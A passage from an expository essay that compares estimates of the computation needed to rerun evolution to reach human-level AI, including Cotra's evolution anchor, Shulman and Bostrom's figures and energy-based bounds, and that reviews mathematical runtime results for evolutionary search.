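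4. Replay a billion years, somewhat longer than nervous systems have existed, in a single year. The simulation then has to run 10^9 times faster than nature did.

Multiplying these together gives the speed that the machine needs:

- cheapest model: 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP/s
- simple model: 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP/s
- most detailed model: 10^25 × 1.2 × 10^10 × 10^9 = about 10^44 FLOP/s

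Shulman and Bostrom published a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should be 10^34, which is 1,000 times higher. Their published figure would require simulating a neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second. The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. They assumed that computers improve tenfold every 6.7 years, or by a factor of 10^15 in a century. Starting from the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s, that would reach about 10^31 FLOP/s, well short of 10^34.

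Over the year of running time, the corrected rates total between 3 × 10^41 and 4 × 10^51 FLOP. The whole spread of ten orders of magnitude comes from the third step, because nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail matters for cognition.

### Cotra's 10^41 FLOP

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar count in a 2020 draft report. She wanted to forecast when developers could afford the computation to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her reasoning, which multiplies three numbers:

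- The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which is about 10^16 seconds. (The exact figure is nearer 2 × 10^16, but Cotra was working in powers of ten.)
- About 10^21 animals were alive at a time. This is the middle of an estimate of 10^20 to 10^22 for nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms.
- Each animal's nervous system did the equivalent of 10^4 FLOP/s.

The animals together performed 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s, and over 10^16 seconds this comes to 10^41 FLOP.

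Cotra chose nematodes because tiny animals are numerous enough to make up for their small brains. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each would perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes, and people did not exist for nearly all of the period. The average ancestor was probably small and did very little computation.

Cotra's total is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, but the two calculations don't confirm each other. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10^4 FLOP/s is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would require about 10^43 FLOP over a billion years, a hundred times Cotra's total.

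The estimate of 10^41 FLOP was one of Cotra's six "biological anchors", which are guesses at the training computation based on facts about biology. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compares them. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 percent and treated it as a soft upper bound. It is based on the assumption that engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection. She gave 5 percent to a lifetime anchor of about 10^28 FLOP, based on the activity of one brain growing to adulthood, and 10 percent to a genome anchor of about 10^33. She gave a combined 65 percent to three anchors based on the size of neural networks, which ranged from 10^32 to 10^37. She kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that all six were much too low.

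### The cost of a world

A count of neurons leaves out the environment that animals sense and act on. Sempere compares this to training AlphaGo to play the board game Go, which required simulating the board as well as the player. Jennifer Lin raised the same problem in a review of Cotra's report. According to *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), she thought a rerun of evolution would also need a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored, and simulated bodies to connect brains to their surroundings. Lin expected the environment to account for a significant fraction of the computation but gave no figure.

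Sempere offered two rough reference points. The video game Minecraft runs on a home computer with a peak speed of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere might need far more computing power than today's supercomputers have. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated totals by assuming that the hardware ran for a billion years. They got 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for an atmospheric simulation on a machine with a peak speed of 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, both negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP.

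However, this figure covers a single world, and a home computer running Minecraft computes only one player's surroundings. If simulating the surroundings of each of Cotra's 10^21 animals took that much computation, the environment would require 10^21 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^16 = 5 × 10^48 FLOP, and the brains' share would be negligible. A worm presumably needs a much simpler world than a human player does, but nobody has worked out how simple it could be.

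Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for the least detailed world in which intelligence might still evolve, and made little progress. A programmer could simulate a smaller planet, leave out species or skip long periods in which little changed. But a smaller planet has fewer habitats and fewer mutations, and microorganisms that never became intelligent still shaped the evolution of the animals that did. Each cut also replaces a fact about evolution's history with a guess about how little would have been enough.

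### Molecules and DNA

The blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* questions whether neurons are the right thing to count. During one lifetime, the activity of neurons improves the brain, so it makes sense to treat that activity as training. Across generations, the DNA improves, and neurons affect it only by helping an animal survive and reproduce, as the heart and gut also do.

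The post therefore counts atoms. It assumes 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, multiplies by 10^6 to cover other life and the environment, and allows one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. The post gives the result as 10^70, but the inputs multiply to 10^60, the figure that Ahuja and Schmidt use. They call the factor of 10^6 arbitrary. They also consider one operation per atom far too low, because atoms interact and the computation needed to simulate them grows faster than their number. The calculation mainly shows how quickly the required computation grows if a simulation has to be physically faithful, and nobody has shown that evolving cognition requires such a simulation.

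*Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* quotes an estimate by Matt Mahoney, who counted the copying of DNA. He put the number of living cells at about 10^31, with 10^6 base pairs (the letters of DNA) in each, and assumed that a cell copies itself about every 10^6 seconds, or twelve days. Three billion years is about 10^17 seconds, enough for 10^11 rounds of copying. This gives 10^31 × 10^6 × 10^11 = 10^48 copied letters. Adding the operations by which cells read genes and build proteins raises the total to nearly 10^50.

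Mahoney compared this with a worldwide computing power of about 10^20 operations per second, growing tenfold every five years, and concluded that computers would match the biosphere in about 2080. This appears to be a match in speed only, because 10^50 operations spread over three billion years is 10^33 per second, and computers would need 65 years to grow from 10^20 to that rate. A replay of evolution that began in 2080 and ran at that speed would take another three billion years.

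The same source quotes a separate estimate of the biosphere's peak speed. If cells read all the DNA on Earth at once, at 30 letters per second, they would perform about 10^39 operations per second. That is a million times Mahoney's average, but cells leave most of their genes unread at any given moment. Reading a letter of DNA is also not a floating-point operation, so neither figure is quite comparable to Cotra's.

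Mahoney's count includes the history of life before animals, which the neuron counts leave out, so in that respect it better suits a search from a minimal starting structure.

### Limits from energy

Ahuja and Schmidt describe a method by Ege Erdil that starts from energy, which avoids the choice between neurons and atoms. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy that the laws of physics allow for erasing one bit of information. It equals k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, it is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. Erdil took Earth's annual energy budget to be 4 × 10^24 joules, enough for about 10^47 erasures a year.

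Erdil then reduced the estimate for four reasons. One floating-point operation probably requires 100 to 1,000 erasures. Physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy per erasure. Evolution used perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth of the energy, and Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than 3 kelvin. Together these lower the estimate by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. He settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

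Ahuja and Schmidt kept the energy budget but replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human being, assuming that people convert energy into computation more efficiently than the average patch of sunlit ground. Their upper bounds are 2 × 10^40 FLOP based on the whole body's energy use and 6 × 10^40 based on the brain's alone, both a little below Cotra's 10^41. Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses are much lower, at 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

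These results are hard to reproduce. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If its brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, as Cotra assumed, the body performs 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of Earth's energy would yield 4 × 10^46 FLOP, a million times more than either upper bound. A single year would yield 4 × 10^37 FLOP, close to the best guesses, so the calculation may have left out the factor of a billion years. Unless this discrepancy is resolved, the calculation is a poor reason to lower Cotra's estimate.

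Energy bounds also have a more basic weakness, which Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge. A computer may need more energy to simulate a process than the process consumed. Even a correct limit on how much computing nature could have done would therefore not limit the resources needed to simulate evolution.

All the totals so far describe a single planet on which evolution succeeded. Earth may have been lucky, in which case the totals understate the computation that evolution would typically need. Using Hanson's model of how rare advanced civilisations are, Erdil estimated that correcting for luck would raise the totals by at most six orders of magnitude. He thought that no correction might be needed if the abilities that matter all appeared within the last ten million years. Both conclusions depend heavily on Hanson's model.

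| Estimate | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Earth's energy, at human efficiency | at most 2 × 10^40 or 6 × 10^40 FLOP |
| Cotra | Neurons of worm-like ancestors | 10^41 FLOP |
| Cotra, with Erdil's largest correction for luck | The same, over more attempts | 10^47 FLOP |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | All neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP |
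| Erdil | Earth's energy, from Landauer's limit | 10^45 FLOP |
| Mahoney | DNA copying, gene reading and protein building | nearly 10^50 operations |
| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* | Atoms | 10^60 operations |

### Why evolution was not brute force

In his 2004 book *What is Thought?*, the physicist Eric Baum counted trials instead of operations, and estimated very roughly that evolution had tested 10^35 creatures in producing humans. Shulman and Bostrom cite a range of 10^30 to 10^40 from the same book. Baum wanted to know whether that many trials would be enough for a brute-force search, which tries every possible program in order of length.

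Evolution ran far too few trials to have found the program in human DNA by trying every possible string. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so 10^35 trials would cover every string up to a length of about 115 bits. Mahoney's figures imply about 10^42 cell divisions, but that many trials would extend the search only to just under 140 bits. Baum estimated the program in human DNA at about 80 million bits, after allowing for the parts that carry little information. The number of possible strings of that length has about 24 million digits.

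Evolution must therefore have succeeded after trying only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's illustration of how that could work. If a method could find the best n-bit program after only n^4 trials, it would need (8 × 10^7)^4, or about 4 × 10^31, trials for 80 million bits, which is within what evolution had available. Baum did not claim to know of such a method. His example shows only that the number of creatures is compatible with a search in which the number of trials grows as a modest power of the program's length.

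Palermo points out that the comparison is loose, since nature has no single best organism. It isn't obvious, for example, whether humans or ants are fitter. But evolution did not need the best possible program, and hill climbing can find good ones with much less computation. It makes a small change to a design that already works and keeps the change if it helps, so each trial builds on the improvements already found.

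Baum also believed that evolution had improved its own method of search. A gene called *ey* works roughly as an instruction to build an eye at a certain place. Once animals had genes like this, a mutation could move or enlarge a whole body part, whereas earlier mutations had mostly made small, useless changes. Evolution took billions of years to produce such genes. If Baum is right, evolution did part of the work that made cognition possible before brains existed, by developing a better genetic encoding, and estimates that start with the first neurons leave that work out.

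### What an engineer could save

Besides skipping the contests between parasites and immune systems, an engineer could select for intelligence more strongly than nature did. In nature, the benefits of a better brain have to outweigh its drawbacks. It uses energy and may delay maturity, and in a dangerous environment an animal is likely to die before it benefits from what it learns. Shulman and Bostrom note that these drawbacks weakened selection for intelligence. An engineer can remove them, so that any improvement in reasoning leads to more copies. The engineer can also arrange tests in order of difficulty, and can learn from past mutations which new ones are likely to fail.

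Shorter tests might save even more computation. Cotra's total includes the computation of every neuron during every second of every life. If an animal lives for 10^6 seconds and a ten-second test would rank it equally well, testing takes five orders of magnitude less computation. But a ten-second test can select only for what an animal does in ten seconds. A search for good learners has to give each candidate time to learn, which removes most of the saving.

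Some shortcuts would reduce only some of the estimates. For example, skipping the evolution of metabolism could greatly reduce Mahoney's estimate of 10^50 operations, but it would not reduce Cotra's estimate of 10^41, which never included it.

Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the combined savings would come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Measuring them directly would require running a natural search and an improved one to the same end point and comparing the computation each used, but no one has run either as far as human-level cognition. Comparisons on small problems may not carry over to large ones. The individual savings also overlap, so multiplying separate estimates of them would overstate the total. For example, a search that rewards only reasoning already avoids the contests with parasites.

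The figures in Cotra's report are assumptions. She assumed that algorithmic progress could reduce the evolution anchor's 2020 requirement by a factor of at most 100,000, from 10^41 FLOP to 10^36. Her genome anchor, at 10^33 FLOP, is eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. It assumes a similarly structured training process that searches much more efficiently by using gradients, which show how to adjust a network's numbers to reduce its error. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn thought evolutionary algorithms were inefficient enough to justify cutting the evolution anchor's weight from 10 percent to 3, but he did not estimate how inefficient they are.

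### From operations to years

The size of these savings determines whether the project is possible. A million chips running at 10^15 FLOP/s each would together sustain 10^21 FLOP/s, 100,000 times the speed of the K computer. At that rate, Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP would take 10^20 seconds, or about three trillion years. The table shows how long the work would take after various savings, starting from Cotra's total and from Erdil's.

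| Orders of magnitude saved | Time for 10^41 FLOP | Time for 10^45 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 trillion years | 32,000 trillion years |
| 5 | 32 million years | 320 billion years |
| 10 | 320 years | 3.2 million years |
| 15 | 28 hours | 32 years |

Shulman and Bostrom's range of possible savings covers nearly every row of this table and extends well past the last. Cotra's total would take centuries with savings of 10 orders of magnitude, and a few days with savings of 15. These times also assume that all the chips are in constant use, although each generation can't start until the results of the previous one are in.

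### The largest training runs

Developers have trained capable AI systems with far less computation than any of these totals. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022, and Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Cotra estimates that ancestral worms together performed 10^25 FLOP every second, so the GPT-4 estimate equals about two seconds of their computation.

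In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's forecast, Scott Alexander reports that the computation used to train frontier models has been growing about 3.6-fold a year. If it has kept that pace since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the largest runs of late 2026 use around 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The worms would have done that much in a little over three minutes. An error of a factor of ten in this extrapolation would hardly matter, because the gap to 10^41 FLOP is nearly 14 orders of magnitude. Closing it at the same pace would take about another 25 years. Part of the growth comes from companies spending more each year, and Cotra assumed that spending on a single run would stop rising faster than the economy once it reached 1 percent of the largest country's output.

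These systems can already do much of what people do at a computer. The research organisation METR measures them by how long the tasks they complete would take a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) includes an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded about half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. Success at such tasks is far beyond anything a nematode can do, though it doesn't establish human-level cognition across virtually all domains.

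### How Cotra's forecast turned out

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Alexander judges that her method held up well, because AI improved steadily with computation as she expected, but that her date now looks about twenty years too late. By 2022 she had moved her estimate to 2040.

Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She was roughly right about spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to become only about 30 percent more efficient each year, and their efficiency tripled annually. Effective computation, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. Over five years, that is growth of about 140,000-fold instead of about 600-fold.

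Cotra based that figure mainly on one study of image-classification programs, and lowered the rate further to be cautious. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems, where there is more left to gain. When another forecaster put the newer growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

None of this tested the evolution anchor. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and Cotra's forecast would barely have changed if she had used only an anchor based on the human brain and tasks that take hours to days. With the evolution anchor alone, the chance of affordable transformative AI reached 50 percent only by about 2090.

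Cotra's evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP, the figure given in both Sempere's quotation from her report and Epoch AI's summary. Alexander's review incorrectly gives it as 10^45 FLOP. That number equals Erdil's estimate from energy, but the review describes it as the computation in animal brains, which is what Cotra counted.

### Is 10^41 an upper bound?

10^41 FLOP now looks far too high as an upper limit on the computation engineers would need if they can use any method. Systems that work for hours on skilled tasks were built with roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred-trillionth as much. This supports the argument from problem difficulty, which does not depend on a particular method.

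It is much weaker evidence about evolutionary search, because developers trained these systems by gradient descent. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each adjustable number in a network to reduce the error, then adjusts all the numbers together, while selection uses only information about which candidates did better. The networks also learned from enormous amounts of writing by humans, whose minds had already evolved, and a search from a minimal starting structure would not have that data.

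Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is not an upper bound for an evolutionary search from minimal starting structure. It starts with animals that already have neurons, includes no computation for simulating their environment, and assumes that one planet's worth of attempts is enough. A more efficient search could still bring the total below 10^41 FLOP, but the savings would have to exceed everything the estimate leaves out.

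## Mathematical results on how long evolutionary search takes

How much computation a well-designed search could save is partly a mathematical question. Mathematicians can sometimes prove how many evaluations a search needs for a given fitness function and mutation rule. For strings of 100 bits, the number ranges from about a thousand to about 10^30, depending on the fitness function.

These results express time as a function of the problem's size, n. A polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n^2. An exponential time multiplies by a fixed factor whenever n grows by one, as 2^n does. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial times as feasible and exponential times as infeasible. This rule is rough, since n^20 is infeasible in practice and an exponential time with a small exponent may be feasible at moderate sizes.

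### One parent and one child

Runtime analysis is the study of how many evaluations a search algorithm needs on average. Much of it concerns the simplest evolutionary search, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one mutated child:

1. Start with a random string of n bits.
2. Copy it, flipping each bit with probability 1/n, so that one bit flips on average.
3. Keep the child if it is at least as fit as the parent. Otherwise keep the parent.
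4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the best string appears.

Three fitness functions show how much the time can vary. OneMax counts the ones in a string of bits. LeadingOnes counts only the ones before the first zero, so 1101 scores 3 on OneMax and 2 on LeadingOnes. The needle in a haystack function gives one string a score of 1 and every other string a score of 0.

Suppose an n-bit string on OneMax has k zeros left. The chance that a mutation flips one of them and nothing else is k × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least k/(en), where e is about 2.718. The next improvement therefore takes at most en/k evaluations on average. Adding these bounds from k = n down to 1 gives en × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n), or about e n ln n. For 100 bits, that is roughly 1,250 evaluations.

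On LeadingOnes, a mutation helps only if it flips the first zero and leaves the ones before it unchanged. *Improved Fixed-Budget Results via Drift Analysis* (2020) gives the exact average number of steps for n bits as (n^2 − n)/2 × ((1 + 1/(n−1))^n − 1), or about 0.86 n^2. For 100 bits, that is about 8,600 steps.

In the needle problem, every string except the target scores the same, so selection cannot guide the search. The algorithm accepts every child and searches at random until it finds the target. According to *Optimal Parameter Choices via Precise Black-Box Analysis* (2018), this takes about 2^n/(1 − e^−c) evaluations for a string of n bits at a mutation rate of c/n. At the usual rate of 1/n, that is about 1.58 × 2^n.

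| Fitness function | Evaluations, 100 bits | Evaluations, 200 bits | Time for 100 bits at a billion evaluations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | 1,250 | 2,900 | about a millionth of a second |
| LeadingOnes | 8,600 | 34,300 | about nine millionths of a second |
| Needle | 2 × 10^30 | 2.5 × 10^60 | 64 trillion years |

Adjusting the algorithm makes little difference by comparison. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives the best fixed mutation rate for LeadingOnes as about 1.59/n, which lowers the average to 0.77 n^2, or 7,700 evaluations. Flipping exactly one bit each time lowers the average to 5,000. On the needle, no method can do better than trying strings without repeats, which takes 2^99 evaluations on average, about a third as many as the (1+1) algorithm needs.

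The encoding helps determine the landscape, and a bad encoding can make an easy problem very hard. Suppose we randomly reassign which string produces which phenotype in the OneMax problem. Every phenotype keeps its fitness, but neighbouring strings no longer have similar fitness. Any search now needs about 2^99 evaluations on average to find the best string, compared with about 1,250 under the original encoding. Real encodings are not random, and experiments with neural networks have measured how much changing the encoding helps.

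The recapitulation argument describes a search closer to LeadingOnes than to the needle, because nervous systems are useful only after bodies, and bodies only after reliable copying. Cognition would be like OneMax only if each part were useful whatever the state of the others. A required order does not by itself make a search slow, since LeadingOnes takes only about seven times as long as OneMax at 100 bits. The search becomes infeasible when many parts must be in place together before any of them helps.

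Nature probably mixes these cases, and many of its mutations make no difference to fitness. Few proofs cover this situation. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) points out that the vast majority of proofs concern problems without large plateaus of equal fitness.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search algorithm is better than any other when averaged over all possible fitness functions. The theorem assumes a finite set of candidates, a finite set of fitness values, and algorithms that never test the same candidate twice. If d is a sequence of m fitness values that an algorithm a might find on fitness function f, then

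Σ over all f of P(d | f, m, a)

is the same for every algorithm a. Evolutionary search therefore does no better, on this average, than picking candidates at random.

Two-bit strings with fitness values of 0 or 1 illustrate the reason. There are 16 possible fitness functions. If the string 00 scores 1, eight remain possible. The neighbouring string 01 scores 1 in four of the eight, and so does the distant string 11. Finding a good string therefore gives no reason to search near it.

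The theorem gives every fitness function equal weight, and nearly all of them have no structure. For 100-bit strings, most can be written down only as a table of about 10^30 entries, whereas OneMax takes one line. Fitness in the physical world does seem to have structure. A child with a few mutations is far more likely to survive than an organism with random DNA, so fit genotypes cluster together.

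The theorem would rule out evolving cognition only if a design's performance gave no information about the performance of similar designs. Human engineers and gradient descent would then fail too, because the theorem covers every method that learns about candidates by testing them. Their success is evidence that the problem has structure, though not necessarily structure that selection can use. *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* calls the worst-case figure of about 2^(n−1) evaluations too pessimistic and describes the field's aim as finding which properties make a landscape easy or hard to search.

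### Valiant's definition of evolvability

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which biological mechanisms can evolve with realistic populations in realistic times. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats an organism as a circuit that responds to its circumstances. The circumstances are n variables, each +1 or −1, such as whether a particular protein is present. An ideal function f gives the best response to each combination x, and the organism's circuit r gives its actual response. Both responses are also +1 or −1. If D(x) is how often combination x occurs, the organism's performance is

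Perf(r) = Σ over x of f(x) × r(x) × D(x)

This is 1 if the organism always responds correctly, −1 if it never does, and 0 if it is right half the time.

A class of ideal functions is evolvable if there is some way of representing and mutating circuits that works for every function in the class, from any starting circuit and for any permitted error ε. "Works" has a precise meaning:

- Each circuit has at most polynomially many mutants to choose among.
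- Selection judges the mutants on polynomially many experiences. It picks one that is measurably better or, if there is none, one that is about as good.
- After polynomially many generations, the circuit's performance is above 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − ε.

All the polynomials are in n and 1/ε. The method must succeed from any starting circuit, so it cannot depend on a favorable starting circuit or a restart.

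Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions, a simple class of functions, are evolvable when all combinations of variable values are equally common. For a monotone conjunction, the right response is +1 exactly when every variable in some unknown subset is +1. A mutation adds a variable to the circuit's subset, removes one, or swaps one for another. With n variables, there are about n^2 possible mutants, few enough for a population to test them all.

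Parity functions are not evolvable under the same conditions. A parity function outputs +1 when an odd number of the variables in its subset are +1. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all combinations, so a circuit that has the subset wrong by even one variable performs no better than chance. With 100 variables, selection has to find the right subset among 2^100 without any partial success to guide it. Whatever the representation, the number of generations or the size of the population has to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

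Yet parity is easy to learn from examples. Each example gives one equation about which variables belong to the subset, and slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to identify the subset among 100 variables. The learner succeeds because it can use each example separately, while selection depends only on an organism's total score.

### Feldman's equivalence

Vitaly Feldman showed in 2008 exactly how much this restriction limits what can evolve. He proved that a class is evolvable in Valiant's sense if and only if a learner can acquire it through correlational statistical queries. Such a learner can only propose a function φ and receive the approximate average of φ(x) × f(x), without ever seeing an individual example.

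*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) outlines both directions of the proof. Selection only compares averages of this kind, so a learner with these queries can imitate any evolutionary process in the model. Conversely, a designer can construct the mutations so that selection's choices answer the learner's queries. The equivalence shows that a suitable representation exists, but the construction builds a learning algorithm into the mutation rule. That is a large amount of starting structure, and nothing in the proof suggests that a minimal start would have it.

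The result is fairly robust. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proved that the same classes remain evolvable when the ideal function slowly changes. How the model scores performance matters more. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) reports that under some other performance measures, evolution can acquire anything a learner could acquire from general statistical queries, which can cover other properties of the examples. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) ran Valiant's model on a computer to check the known results and to test cases without conclusive proofs, such as majority functions.

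These limits would apply directly to cognition only if genes specified the cognitive function itself and the only feedback were one total score. But animals also learn from individual experiences during their lives, so evolution could produce an animal that can learn parity without encoding a parity function in its genes. The theory would then restrict which learning mechanisms can evolve, and nobody knows whether the ones behind human cognition are in an evolvable class.

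Some cognitive scientists explain quick thinking by supposing that evolution equipped the mind with efficient shortcuts, such as a toolbox of rules of thumb or a collection of specialised modules. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* uses complexity theory to prove that no algorithm can reliably find such designs with polynomial resources. Evolving general-purpose problem solving is tractable, but the mind must then do the hard computing itself. The proof concerns whether evolution can solve every case of the design problem, but natural evolution needed to solve only one.

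Valiant proposed that complex organisms evolved in stages, each with its own target, rather than towards a single target. In this process, which he called "evolvable target pursuit", the environment and the results of earlier stages bring the next target within reach. An experimenter can imitate this by rewarding intermediate functions, as researchers have done with self-replicating programs. The theory gives a feasible time for each stage, but not the number of stages on the way to human-level cognition or a method for choosing them.

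### Waiting for a new gene

*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) studies how long a population takes to discover a function it lacks entirely. It models a DNA sequence as L letters from a four-letter alphabet. The target is the set of sequences that differ from a central sequence in at most a given fraction of positions. All sequences outside the target have the same fitness.

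Where fitness is flat, the population drifts, usually away from the target. Suppose half of the letters match the central sequence. A random mutation has a 1/2 chance of spoiling a matching letter but only a 1/6 chance of correcting a wrong one, because it must hit a wrong letter (1/2) and then change it to the right one of three alternatives (1/3). The two chances are equal only when three quarters of the letters are wrong, as in a typical random sequence.

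Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the expected discovery time is polynomial in the sequence length L if the target extends to sequences with three quarters of their letters wrong, and exponential if it stops short of that. The exponential result holds even if the search starts just outside the target.

A typical bacterial gene has about 1,000 letters. If a sequence could perform the new function with up to half of its letters wrong, which is an extremely generous assumption, only about one sequence in 10^64 would work. Bacteria have had at most about 10^14 generations since life began. Even 10^24 independent searches lasting that long would make only 10^38 attempts, with about a one in 10^26 chance of success.

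According to Chatterjee and colleagues, recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, shortens the discovery time by at most a factor proportional to L. That saving is negligible when the time is exponential. *Satisfiability and Evolution*, by Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues, proves a more favourable result for sexual populations in which some combinations of genes have a small advantage. If the population is polynomially large, those combinations can spread to nearly all of its members in polynomial time. The polynomial also depends on how rare the combinations are at the start, so the time is exponential if only one genotype in 2^n has the advantage.

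A process that Chatterjee and colleagues call regeneration can make the search feasible. Suppose gene duplication keeps producing new copies of a working gene that is only k mutations away from the new function. Most copies drift away, but a few acquire the right mutations first. If k is 3 and the gene's length L is 1,000 letters, the first mutation has a 3 in 3,000 chance of correcting one of the wrong letters, the second 2 in 3,000 and the third 1 in 3,000. The chance of all three in a row is about one in 4.5 billion. A large bacterial population could make that many attempts.

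For any fixed k, the number of attempts is polynomial in L, but the exponent grows with k. With k = 10, the same calculation gives about 10^28 attempts. The copies therefore have to start very close to the target.

How far these results apply to cognition depends on whether partial versions of its components are useful. If a partial eye or a crude memory helps, the landscape isn't flat and the exponential bound doesn't apply. Useful sequences may also be common, since biochemists have isolated a new ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a reaction, from a pool of random sequences. Regeneration can explain how evolution reached later innovations once it had a stock of working genes, but it helps little in a search from a minimal start, which has no working parts to copy.

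### Peaks that evolution cannot reach in time

Evolution may take too long to reach a fitness peak even when every step raises fitness. In a smooth landscape, where each gene has one best state regardless of the other genes, a population reaches the peak in at most n fitness-increasing steps, where n is the number of genes. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) examines what happens when genes interact.

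He used the NK model, a standard model of rugged landscapes. It has n genes, and each contributes an amount of fitness that depends on its own state and on the states of K other genes. The total fitness is the sum of the contributions. Kaznatcheev proved two results for K = 2:

- Finding a local peak, where no single mutation improves fitness, is at least as hard as any problem in a large class of local search problems. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial method solves them all. If they are right, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a peak on every such landscape, even with sex or large mutations.
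- On some of these landscapes there are starting points from which every uphill path has at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. This result needs no unproven assumption.

A landscape with a single peak can also take a long time to climb. Kaznatcheev adapted a theorem about linear programming to show that some single-peaked landscapes with n genes have a route of at most n steps to the peak from every genotype, but a population that takes random uphill steps will almost certainly miss it and need at least e^(c × n^(1/3)) steps. The theorem doesn't give a value for the constant c. If c were 1, a thousand genes would take about 22,000 steps, which is easily feasible, but a million genes would take about 10^43.

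Long-term experiments with *E. coli* are consistent with slow climbs toward a fitness peak. One population was still gaining fitness after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. But Kaznatcheev concedes that this population might have been moving from one easily reached peak to another.

The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* describes his 2019 paper in *Genetics*, in which he argues that such landscapes are more like mazes than mountains. He finds this cause for optimism, because a population that can't reach a peak in any feasible time always has room to improve, so evolution can continue indefinitely even in an unchanging environment.

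A search for human-level cognition has to reach a certain level of ability, which need not be a fitness peak. A population on an exponentially long climb might pass that level early or late, so the theorems would rule out a feasible search only if the level lay near the end of every path. The theorems also describe the worst landscapes that the model allows, while a designer can choose the encoding and the tests that shape the landscape.

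### Which landscapes are easy to climb

*When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes a large class of fitness landscapes that many search methods climb quickly. In these landscapes, the genes have an order, and the best state of each gene depends only on the genes before it. A search that takes random uphill steps reaches the peak in a polynomial number of steps, but one that always takes the step with the largest gain can need exponentially many. An engineer who selects more strongly than nature does will therefore not always reach the peak sooner.

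In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) showed that even very simple patterns of interaction between genes can make every uphill search take exponentially long. They measured simplicity by pathwidth. A pathwidth of three means that someone could go through all the interactions in sequence while keeping at most four genes in view at a time. They built a landscape from a chain of small modules, each with eight genes, and proved that every uphill path from a particular starting point is exponentially long.

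Earlier examples had a pathwidth of at least four, and Kaznatcheev and Volgering conjecture that none exists with a pathwidth of two. If n genes interact in pairs that form a tree, the climb takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for 100 genes.

A method that is given the interactions between genes can solve these landscapes in polynomial time. It works through the chain a few genes at a time, recording the best result for each combination of the genes that connect to the next part. Designers who know how a problem's parts interact can thus be exponentially faster than any search that accepts only improvements. This supports Turing's expectation that an intelligent experimenter would outpace natural selection.

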